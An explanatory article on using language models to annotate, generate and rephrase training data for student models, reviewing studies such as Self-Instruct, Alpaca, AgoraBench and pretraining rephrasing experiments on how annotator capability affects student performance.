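# Language models as annotators of training data for other models: how the annotator's capability affects the student

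## What it means for one language model to annotate data for another

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It learns from examples, and for a long time people wrote nearly all of them. Developers now give much of that work to other language models, which write exercises, answer them, label existing text, rewrite it, grade it and discard the worst of it. A model that does any of this is an *annotator*, and a model trained on the result is its *student*. Researchers who study distillation, the practice of training one model to imitate another, call the annotator the *teacher*.

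Any model can serve as annotator or student. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines teacher and student by their roles in a transfer of knowledge, so a system that learns from its own earlier work can be both. More commonly, developers use one model to annotate data for another because a small student is cheaper to run than its teacher, or because they can reproduce some of what a closed commercial model does without access to its internals.

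A more capable annotator often produces a better student, but exceptions are common enough that the details of the annotation process matter, and so does what "capable" means.

### One exercise, from seed to training

In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues described a pipeline that several later projects copied. Their annotator was GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They started with 175 seed tasks that they and their labmates had written by hand.

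A program draws eight instructions from the pool of tasks, six that people wrote and two that the annotator wrote earlier, and puts them in a prompt. The annotator continues the list with a new instruction, such as "Decide whether this sentence contains a grammatical error." It must then write a sentence and the answer. When GPT-3 wrote the sentence first, the sentence was usually grammatical, so almost every example would have had the same answer. For tasks with a small set of possible answers, Wang and colleagues therefore had the annotator write the answer first, such as "contains an error", and then a sentence to match.

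The program then keeps a new instruction only if its wording overlaps little with every instruction already in the pool (a score below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences). It also drops tasks that mention images or graphs, and items that pair the same input with different outputs. None of these rules check whether the answer is correct, so an item that labels a faultless sentence "contains an error" would pass. One of the researchers reviewed 200 items by hand and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct, and only 54% of the items were sound in every part.

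A developer can then refine the data. Wang and colleagues kept their instructions and inputs but had InstructGPT-003, a stronger OpenAI model, regenerate all the answers. GPT-3 did 10% better when trained on the new answers than on the old ones. Because only the answers changed, this is early and fairly clean evidence that a better annotator can help.

Not every pipeline has all these steps. A developer who already has plenty of real inputs needs an annotator only for the answers, and labelling real inputs can improve the student much more than inventing new ones. In *Text Data Augmentation in Low-Resource Settings via Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Kaddour and Liu (2023) trained a small student to tell whether one text follows from another. With 125 human-labelled examples, it reached 61% accuracy. Adding 2,000 examples that the annotator wrote from scratch raised this to 67%, while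 adding 2,000 existing texts with the annotator's labels raised it to 83%. This is probably because the existing texts came from the same collection as the test texts, which invented texts may not resemble.

### Supervised fine-tuning and loss

The last step is training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer adjusts a model that has already learned from a large body of text so that it reproduces given answers to given instructions. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, write the quantity to minimise as

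$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $x$ an instruction with its input, $y$ the annotator's answer and $\theta$ the student's parameters. The student predicts each token of $y$ from $x$ and the tokens before it, and $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens. Negating this sum and dividing by the number of tokens gives the average *loss* per token. A lower loss means that the model assigns the text a higher probability per token.

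*Perplexity* is the loss on another scale, $e^{\text{loss}}$. If the student gives every token of an answer a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the loss is 3.0 and the perplexity is 20, as if the student were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens at each step.

Loss is useful before training as well as during it. Xu and colleagues use the student's average loss on an annotator's answers to measure *compatibility*, or how well the text fits what the student can already predict. High loss may mean that the answers are too hard for the student. If the loss is very low, the student has little to learn from the answers because it would have written them anyway.

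### Three ways to check an answer

SFT raises the probability of whatever the annotator wrote, whether or not it is correct. The formula has no term for correctness, so any judgement of quality has to come from elsewhere.

One option is a *verifier*, a check that does not depend on the annotator's opinion, such as comparing a result with a known answer or running a program against its tests. A wrong answer is unlikely to pass a verifier just because it is written confidently, but verifiers exist only for tasks whose outcomes can be checked.

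For everything else, developers usually use another model. A *reward model* is trained, typically on people's choices between pairs of answers, to give any answer a score that predicts human preference. Xu and colleagues had the model Gemma-2-9b-it write five answers to each instruction and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 13.9% on two benchmarks when trained on the best answers, 13.8% when trained on random ones, and 12.0% when trained on the worst. The reward model was therefore better at identifying bad answers than exceptional ones.

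Those benchmark scores came from *judges*, language models that compare or grade answers. Here, GPT models chose the better of two answers, one from the student and one from a reference model.

A model that verifies work against a reference answer can also be acting as a judge, because it must be capable enough to recognise when the work is correct. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes tutoring dialogues between two copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Only the tutor has the reference answer to a mathematics problem, and it decides when the pupil has solved it. A pupil at medium reasoning effort took 1.4 to 1.9 turns on average when the tutor was set to high effort, and 3.3 when the tutor was set to low. The K2 team did not check whether the extra turns came from real mistakes or from the tutor failing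 to recognise correct work.

### The annotator's text or its probabilities

A student can learn from what a teacher writes or from the probabilities behind the writing. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Tanzania is". The teacher's text contributes one continuation, "Dodoma". Its probabilities might show 0.85 for Dodoma, 0.10 for Dar es Salaam and a sliver for everything else, which tells the student which wrong answer is nearly right and how firmly to hold the correct one. Training on probabilities replaces the single target with the whole distribution:

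$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -\sum_t \sum_{v} q(v\mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p_\theta(v\mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for each possible token $v$ at position $t$. If $q$ puts all its weight on the token that appears in the text, this reduces to ordinary SFT on that answer.

Probabilities carry more information per token than text, but they are harder to get. Kaddour and Liu point out that commercial services often expose probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens at each position. The annotator and student must also divide text into the same tokens, or someone must translate between their vocabularies. Text avoids both problems, so any model that answers questions, including a closed one, can serve as an annotator through its text.

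### Size, score and data skill

People call a model more capable when it has more parameters, when it scores higher on benchmarks, or when students trained on its data perform better. These measures are easy to confuse because they often rise together, but the evidence on annotators makes little sense unless readers distinguish them.

A larger annotator can produce worse training data than a smaller one. Kaddour and Liu fine-tuned two annotators, with 20 billion and 175 billion parameters, on 1% of a dialogue dataset and had each write replies for a further 10%. A student trained on the smaller model's replies scored 39.6 on ROUGE-L, against 31.5 with the larger model's. The smaller annotator also did better on the task itself, scoring 34.6 to the larger model's 27.7, so benchmark score, unlike size, predicted which annotator would produce better training data. The comparison covers a single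 dataset, and they tuned the larger model with its provider's default settings, which may have held it back. Still, it shows that parameter count is no substitute for measuring an annotator's benchmark performance or its skill at producing training data.

An annotator's benchmark score can also be a poor guide to how well its students perform. Xu and colleagues compared twenty annotators and found that Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct produced worse students than the weaker 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. GPT-4, then a common choice for writing training data, did worse still. The same 4-billion-parameter student averaged 5.7% when trained on GPT-4's answers and 14.9% when trained on those of Gemma-2-9b-it. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the judges preferred longer ones, which would mean that part of the gap came from how the students were judged.

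Data skill depends on the student, the kind of annotation and the test used to evaluate the student, as well as on the annotator. The AgoraBench benchmark measures it by how much a student improves after training on the annotator's data. Research on the *capacity gap* has found that a student can learn less from a much stronger teacher than from one closer to its own level.

### From Self-Instruct to the imitation warning

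In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-3 was both the annotator and the student. After training on exercises it had written itself, its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar language tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI had trained with human-written answers and private user data, scored 40.8. Before the training, GPT-3 mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant or repetitive text. The exercises taught it the form of a reply, but they cannot have given it new knowledge because they were its own output.

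Researchers then turned to stronger annotators. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 exercises for less than $500, then trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for less than $100. In a blind comparison rated by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues also reported that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For example, it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. A few months later, Microsoft researchers published *Orca*, which trained a 13-billion-parameter student on answers in which GPT-4 explained its reasoning step by step, so that the student could imitate the reasoning as well as the final answer.

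Some students had seemed to nearly match a commercial model for a few hundred dollars, and Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined this more closely in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the students did no better than the base model without this training, and sometimes did worse.

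The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81%, compared with 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expertise, or without the time to look things up, mistook confident and well-organised answers for correct ones, as did GPT-4 when used as a judge.

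Imitation did work for a narrow skill, which limits the negative result. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20. Training it on the broad mix of conversations lowered the score to 15, while training it on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised the score to 27, close to ChatGPT's own 31. Format probably explains part of both changes, since the conversations taught the model to give long replies and the test required only a few words. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help more than additional imitation data. They thought that broad imitation would need a dataset much closer to the scale of pre-training, the first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, and they were unsure that anyone could or should build one.

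### Model-written data in 2026

Developers have since built datasets of that size. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model's training data, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages, for instance as questions and answers or in a more instructive tone. Rephrasing is quite different from answering from the annotator's own knowledge, because the annotator has a source document to work from.

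Closed laboratories disclose less about how much synthetic data they use. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and academic partners, many recent major releases use some form of synthetic rephrasing.

PleIAs and its partners went further and used no web text. They used a frontier model to train two small annotators, which then turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A 600-million-parameter student trained only on this corpus beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs, even after those models had received extra instruction training. It led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. It lagged well behind other small models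 on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect from such narrow sources.

The largest of these efforts is *K2-Horizon*, with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, more than 60,000 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues gave any of their students. The K2 team left most of this data unverified and did not compare mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. The team argues that every token is a small training example, so a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of tokens of sound work. Filtering for correct results would discard that work and make the data less varied. This argument holds only if most steps in a failed solution are sound, which depends on the annotator. The annotators for the mathematics and code were mainly GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, open models much smaller than the largest K2-Horizon student, which has 375 billion parameters.

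## How much capability each kind of annotation needs

An annotator that rewrites a web page has the facts in front of it, whereas one that writes a new mathematics problem and its solution has to supply everything itself. Each job should therefore have a minimum capability, below which the annotator's text is of little use, and harder jobs should have higher minimums. Several experiments have changed only the annotator, so their results can be used to check this for each job.

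### AgoraBench

*Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk et al., 2024) introduces AgoraBench, a benchmark for comparing annotators. Six annotators wrote new pairs of instructions and answers, answered existing instructions, and improved existing pairs. They did each of these three jobs in mathematics, code and general instruction following, making nine settings. Within each setting, all six used the same prompt and starting material, and each produced 10,000 examples. Kim and colleagues then trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on each unfiltered dataset with SFT and tested it on two benchmarks from the same domain.

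Their measure is *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score}(S_{D}) - \text{score}(S_{\varnothing})}{\text{score}(S_{\text{ref}}) - \text{score}(S_{\varnothing})}\times 100$$

Here $S_{\varnothing}$ is the base model and $S_D$ is the same model after training on the annotator's data. The reference $S_{\text{ref}}$ is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's finished version of the base model, reportedly trained on more than 10 million human-curated examples. Suppose the base model scores 20 on a benchmark and Meta's version scores 60. A student that scores 40 has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 50%. A score of 64 gives a PGR of 110%, and a drop to 16 gives −10%. PGR has weaknesses, such as becoming erratic when the gap is small.

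The table gives each annotator's average PGR for the three jobs. It lists the annotators from best to worst problem solver, measured by their own average score on the six benchmarks.

| Annotator | Own benchmark score | New pairs | Answers | Improvement | Overall PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8 | 35.2 | 6.7 | 29.5 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.4 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 5.5 | 19.2 |
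| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.0 | 10.1 | 24.0 | −0.2 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6 | 24.9 | 21.5 | −4.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 5.6 | 15.9 |

### Writing new instructions with answers

For the first job, the annotators were given a few human-written examples at a time and wrote more like them, much as GPT-3 did in *Self-Instruct*. GPT-4o was best in all three domains. Four of the other five annotators were within three points of each other on average, although their own benchmark scores ranged from 50 to 80.

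The results for code are the hardest to explain. Llama-3.1-8B recovered 55.7% of the gap and Llama-3.1-70B 58.7%, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet recovered 23.4% and Llama-3.1-405B 12.6%. Yet Claude and the 405B model are better at solving coding problems than the two smaller Llamas. GPT-4o also graded their code answers higher on a scale of 1 to 5, giving Claude's an average of 4.03 and the 405B model's 3.74, compared with 2.51 for the 8B model's. Claude's exercises may have been too hard to prepare a student for the short functions in the tests, since GPT-4o rated their difficulty at 4.03 and that of the other models' exercises at about 3.5. Difficulty doesn't explain the 405B model's low result, because its exercises were about as difficult as the 8B model's. Kim and colleagues list a single random seed for training, so chance may have affected the results.

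This one setting also accounts for the 8B model's overall lead over the 405B model in the table, 15.9 to 11.3. Without it, both average about 11. The 405B model was ahead in five of the nine settings and behind in four. Fifty times as many parameters therefore brought no dependable advantage, but these results don't show that the 8B model was the better annotator.

In mathematics, the annotators' scores were closer together, from 6.5 to 20.6, probably because human-written examples diluted the annotator's contribution. Students in this job trained on the human-written examples as well as the new ones, and mathematics had 14,856 human-written examples, compared with 874 for code and 503 for instruction following.

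*Polyglot Teachers* (2026) compared annotators for multilingual data and also found that the number of parameters did not significantly predict how useful an annotator was. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of the largest models compared, ranked in the bottom half for every student.

### Answering given instructions

An annotator that only writes answers does not need to be able to invent good instructions, but the developer still has to get them from somewhere. AgoraBench took its 10,000 instructions per domain from datasets made with *Magpie*, a method that gets instructions out of a chat model without seed examples. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show whose turn it is. The developer gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model has learned what tends to follow that marker, so it writes a plausible user instruction. The developer then gives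 the model this instruction in the ordinary way to get an answer. For AgoraBench, Kim and colleagues discarded the original answers and had each of their six annotators write new ones.

Here the annotators' average PGR, which runs from 35.2% for GPT-4o to 19.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, ranks them in exactly the same order as their own benchmark scores. There is no sign that extra capability stops helping beyond some level. The two rankings match less closely within each domain, where GPT-4o-mini came first in mathematics (48.1%), Claude in code (44.5%) and GPT-4o in instruction following (30.3%).

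Kim and colleagues concluded that problem-solving ability does not predict skill as an annotator, because they found no strong correlation between the two in either the overall averages or all 54 individual scores. Six annotators are too few to prove that it does for any one job, but pooling the jobs hides the fact that better solvers tended to be better annotators when the job was to solve problems. Xu and colleagues' ranking of annotators at that job was much less orderly, partly because the best source of answers depends on the size of the student.

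### Improving existing pairs

A developer may have plenty of instructions and answers that are too simple or too brief. *Evol-Instruct*, the method behind the WizardLM models, has an annotator make an existing problem more complex. "Name three prime numbers" might become "Name three prime numbers whose sum is also prime, and show that it is." AgoraBench used a looser version, in which the annotator could improve the instruction, the answer or both. For mathematics and instruction following, the annotator started with question-and-answer pairs from the web. For code, it started with simple requests from the programming site Stack Overflow, each with one to three lines of code.

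This job produced the smallest gains and the only losses. Claude-3.5-Sonnet had the highest average, 17.9%, ahead of GPT-4o at 6.7%. Five of the eighteen individual scores were negative, meaning the student did worse than the base model. All three Llama models had negative scores in mathematics, and the 70B model's was the lowest at −21.8%. In code, GPT-4o scored −8.8% and GPT-4o-mini −11.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.4%, nearly as high as Claude's 16.1%.

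PGR compares the student with the base model, not with a student trained on the unimproved pairs, so some of the damage may have come from the pairs themselves. But every annotator started with the same pairs, so they cannot explain the differences between annotators. An annotator that edits can make a good example worse, and a model that is good at solving problems is not necessarily good at recognizing which parts of someone else's work should stay as they are.

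### Labelling and writing examples for classifiers

A classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of labels, such as news topics. To make its training data, an annotator can label existing texts or start from a label and write a text to match. Kaddour and Liu's student model learned more from labelled real texts than from texts the annotator wrote, but labelling requires real texts, which are harder to find in some languages and for some tasks.

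Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, tested how well a student model can learn from texts that its annotator writes. They gave the annotator, Llama-3-70B, ten human-labelled examples and had it write 200 texts for every label, in eleven languages including English, Welsh and Telugu. The tasks were to identify a text's sentiment, its topic or the speaker's intent. Llama also reviewed its texts and rejected unsuitable ones, such as those in the wrong language. The researchers then trained smaller models on the remaining texts and compared them with Llama, which classified the test texts without seeing any examples.

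About 50 invented texts were enough for the smaller models to outperform their annotator, and with the full set they led by ten percentage points on average. The lead was 13 to 18 points in languages with few resources, depending on how the small model used the examples, and 5 to 11 points in English and German. An annotator can therefore be useful for a task it does not do especially well. Writing a sentence asking for an alarm is probably easier than choosing which of ten intents fits someone else's sentence. The comparison also favoured the students, because the invented texts passed on some information from the ten human-labelled examples, which the annotator did not have when classifying.

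The advantage depended on the task. For intent classification, the students overtook the annotator with ten examples. For sentiment, a common task that large models already do well, a conventional classifier trained on the invented texts stayed about five points behind the annotator in English and German. Up to about 100 examples, human-labelled texts were no better for training than invented ones. Beyond that, students kept improving on human-labelled texts but levelled off on invented ones, which Pecher and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. With 400 examples, the gap reached ten points in low- and medium-resource languages.

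Pecher and colleagues used only one annotator, so they did not test how large it needs to be. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) compares Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. For classifying news by topic, the prompting method made a large difference with the two smaller annotators and very little with the largest, so a capable annotator could apparently make up for a poor method. For summarisation, results fluctuated moderately with annotator size.

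Writing examples also seems to take more capability than checking them. In *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model writes annotated texts to train a student to find arguments in text, and a second model checks them and gives the writer feedback. The writer and checker normally had 8 billion parameters each. Using a smaller writer reduced the student's performance more than using a smaller checker, which made only a marginal difference. Replacing the checker with a much simpler kind of model, however, made the feedback less useful.

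### Rephrasing web text for pretraining

Rephrasing is the most constrained of these jobs and the one developers do most, so using a larger annotator than necessary is expensive. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), from Hugging Face and two academic partners, looked for the smallest annotator that rephrases well enough. They had annotators with 135 million to 27 billion parameters rewrite web pages. They then trained students from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original web text, and ran twelve tests on each student.

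In the main comparison, annotators from Google's Gemma 3 family turned each page into a math word problem with a worked solution. The table shows the average score of two students, and the smaller student's scores on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension).

| Gemma 3 annotator | Average, 1.2B student | Average, 6.2B student | GSM8K, 1.2B student | SQuAD v2, 1.2B student |
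|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 13.80 | 14.39 | 10.60 | 44.42 |
| 1B | 15.31 | 16.85 | 12.36 | 53.81 |
| 4B | 15.06 | 16.69 | 13.51 | 46.03 |
| 12B | 14.68 | 17.06 | 13.96 | 43.39 |
| 27B | 14.76 | 16.69 | 14.30 | 42.08 |

On average, students gain little from annotators larger than 1 billion parameters. For the 6.2-billion-parameter student, moving from the 270M annotator to the 1B annotator added 2.46 points, and moving from 1B to 12B added another 0.21. The second gain is within the variation between repeated training runs, which Niklaus and colleagues measured at 0.16 to 0.49 points. Students with 0.5 and 2.9 billion parameters also got most of their gain from the move to the 1B annotator.

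Although the average plateaued, arithmetic improved with every larger annotator, while reading comprehension peaked at 1B and then fell. Without reading comprehension, the average is slightly higher for the 27B annotator than for the 1B one. The web page supplies the facts for a word problem, but the annotator has to do the arithmetic, and additional capability continued to help with that.

A more demanding prompt required a larger annotator. *Guided Rewrite*, a prompt from the earlier REWIRE project, has the annotator take the role of an expert, write out its reasoning and plan, and then rewrite the page to improve it. With this prompt, students scored 13.29 with the 270M annotator, 13.72 with the 1B and 14.58 with the 4B. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that the smaller models could not carry out all its steps.

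Among Hugging Face's own SmolLM2 models, larger annotators produced better students. Students scored 12.69 when the annotator had 135 million parameters, 14.45 when it had 360 million and 15.88 when it had 1.7 billion. The family has no larger model, so the experiment cannot show where the gains would have stopped. The SmolLM2 annotators used a different prompt from Gemma's, one that asked for a tutorial, so the two sets of student scores are not directly comparable.

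Among annotators of about this size, the choice of family mattered more than moving from Gemma's 1B model to its 27B model. Averaged over four prompts, SmolLM2 scored 16.55, Falcon 3 came second with 15.54, and Qwen 3 came last with 14.49, though all three have 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM2's training included rewriting tasks, which probably helped. Its output was also more varied. In a sample of 1,000 word problems, all of Qwen's included a problem and a solution as instructed, but 115 began with the same words. Only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution, but its most common opening appeared just three times. Niklaus and colleagues call Qwen's repetitiveness *template collapse* and argue that variety helped the student more than following the format did.

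*FinePhrase*, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, took about 14,700 GPU hours to produce with SmolLM2-1.7B. REWIRE's developers thought successful rewriting needed a 70-billion-parameter annotator, and theirs took about 352,000 GPU hours to produce 400 billion tokens. Students trained on any of FinePhrase's four formats did better than students trained on REWIRE's data.

Other experiments also found a minimum useful annotator size and a plateau above it, although the sizes differed. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages, and trained a 1B student. The 8B annotator was consistently better than the 3B. The 70B was no better than the 8B at turning pages into questions and answers, and consistently worse at rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb*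 (2025) puts the threshold for good rephrasing at about 3 billion parameters. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), which includes a small test on 1.3 million tokens, reports that rephrasing helps only at sufficient scale and that the benefit eventually stops growing with the annotator's capability.

### Text that does lasting harm

An annotator below the plateau may still be worth using. Gemma's 270M model, the smallest, helped less than the larger ones. But with it as annotator, the 1.2-billion-parameter student still scored 13.80, compared with 11.82 for a student trained only on the web text that made up the other half of the mixture.

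Synthetic text can be bad enough to leave a student worse off. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) pretrained a small language model on synthetic text and then trained it on real Wikipedia articles. They made three synthetic datasets with one annotator, the small model DistilGPT-2, and varied the quality by changing how it generated text. For the best dataset, DistilGPT-2 continued 32 tokens of a real article at a *temperature* of 0.9, where it mostly chooses likely words. For the worst, it continued four tokens at a temperature of 4.0, where it chooses unlikely words almost as often as likely ones.

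The best text lowered the student's eventual loss on real articles, and more of it helped more. Text of middling quality helped less, and only in larger amounts. The worst text raised the loss, and the student had not recovered even after 50 million tokens of real text. The annotator was always the same, so this is evidence about the quality of the text and not directly about the annotator's size. The student also had only 16 million parameters, and the worst text was close to gibberish, much worse than even a small current model would write in normal use.

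Li and Zou's theory explains why real data may fail to undo the harm. In their simplest case, the student has a single number to learn, whose true value is $\theta$. It starts at $w_0$, and the annotator's data points to a wrong value, $\theta+\delta$, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The student trains first on $M$ synthetic examples and then on real ones. The synthetic stage lowers its expected error if and only if

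$$\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M} < (w_0-\theta)^2$$

The left side is the annotator's error, with a systematic part and a random part, and the right side is the student's error before training. Suppose the student starts 3 away from the truth, so the right side is 9. If the annotator's data is off by 2 and has a noise variance of 100, the condition becomes $4 + 100/M < 9$, which holds for more than 20 examples. If the data is off by 4, the left side is always above 16, so the condition fails however many examples there are. Later training on real data shrinks the difference that the synthetic stage made, but it cannot make a harmful synthetic stage helpful.

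In this model, the minimum annotator quality depends on the student. A student that starts close to the truth needs a better annotator than one that starts far away. A large volume of text can compensate for the annotator's random mistakes but not for systematic ones. Real language models are much more complicated than a single number, so the inequality is more useful for explaining the experiment than for choosing annotators.

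### One pattern or several

The rephrasing experiments fit well with the idea that the minimum capability an annotator needs rises with the difficulty of the task. Within the Gemma family, the minimum was higher when the prompt required a plan before the rewrite. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) describes a similar contrast between two ways of teaching a model new knowledge. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter Llama annotator with a 70-billion-parameter one brought no meaningful gain when the annotator wrote questions and answers. But when it wrote whole documents, the student learned more per token from the larger model's text, enough for documents to match questions and answers.

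These cases suggest defining difficulty more exactly, as how much the annotator must add to its source. A short question needs little beyond the page, a full document needs structure and connections, and a word problem needs correct arithmetic. *BeyondWeb* makes the same distinction between rephrasing and writing from scratch, where the annotator is the source of the knowledge and its size matters much more. Kang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their 7-billion-parameter annotator produced useful rephrased text, and a mixture containing one third of it reached the same loss as plain web text with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Used alone, textbook chapters that the same annotator wrote from keywords were notably worse than web text. At one third of the mixture, they overtook plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens. But Kang and colleagues did not try a stronger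 annotator on the textbooks, so the format may be the problem.

The minimum annotator size varies between studies. For rephrasing, it was about 1 billion parameters in one study, 3 billion in another and somewhere above 3 billion in a third, though the studies used different families of annotators, prompts and tests. A developer can also lower the minimum with a better prompt. Kim and colleagues spent more than two hours refining AgoraBench's prompts, then wrote others in under ten minutes for comparison. When annotators wrote new pairs, the hasty prompt lowered PGR by 3.0 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.0 for Llama-3.1-70B and 6.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Annotators that were weaker at solving problems lost more, and the order was the same when they improved existing pairs. Asking for new pairs in JSON, a structured data format, lowered PGR by between 7 and 9 points on average for all three annotators,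 and by more than 20 in code.

Above the minimum capability, a task's difficulty is a poor guide to which annotator to choose. Answering given instructions is hard, and more capable annotators produced better students on that task throughout the range. Writing new exercises and improving old ones are also hard, but Llama-3.1-8B beat much stronger models at both when the subject was code. A minimum cannot explain this, because GPT-4o can do anything in these exercises that Llama-3.1-8B can. The difference must come from the text each annotator wrote. Kim and colleagues measured several properties of that text, including its difficulty, quality, variety and predictability to the student. Together with the annotator's own benchmark scores, these properties accounted for about a third of the variation in PGR, considerably more than the benchmark scores did alone.

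## When answers from a stronger model train a worse student

AgoraBench used a single student with 8 billion parameters, and when its six annotators answered given instructions, those that were better at solving problems produced better students. Xu and colleagues studied the same task with more annotators and smaller students, and found several cases where a larger model's answers trained a worse student than a smaller model's. Later studies found similar cases in mathematical reasoning. Researchers disagree about how much can be concluded from these cases, partly because some of the students would have done better without the training.

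### Twenty annotators, five students

Xu and colleagues had nineteen open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, answer the same 100,000 Magpie instructions, then trained five base models on each set of answers. They used a twentieth annotator, GPT-4, only in a separate comparison. They tested the students on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where GPT judges compare the students' answers with those of a version of GPT-4. A student's score is the average of its win rates on the two benchmarks, with the AlpacaEval 2 rate corrected for answer length. All the scores are low because the students were small and their opponent was strong.

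The table gives the scores for ten of the annotators, with one column for each student.

| Annotator | Qwen2-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Minitron-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 4.3 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 5.4 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 4.7 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.8 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
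| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.4 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 6.7 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 9.0 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.3 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.3 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 15.0 |

Gemma-2-9b was a better annotator than Gemma-2-27b for four of the five students, and for three of them the difference was 1.4 to 1.7 points. Llama-3.1-70B also beat the 405B model for four students, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Chance could account for differences that small, since the Minitron student's score ranged from 12.5 to 13.4 when Xu and colleagues trained it on four different samples of 80,000 instructions. The Llama results therefore show no visible benefit from the 405B model's extra size, but they don't establish that it did harm.

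The Qwen2.5 family doesn't fit the pattern well. Its 7B model was a better teacher than its 32B model for four of the five students, but its 72B model was better than both for all five. With Minitron as the student, the 72B model beat the 7B by nearly five points.

Two students, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, learned most from answers written by their own finished chat versions. This has no practical use, because a developer who has the finished version does not need to make another, but it suggests that familiar text is easier to learn from. Familiarity is not enough, though, since Qwen2-1.5B scored 1.8 when trained on its own chat version's answers, almost its worst result.

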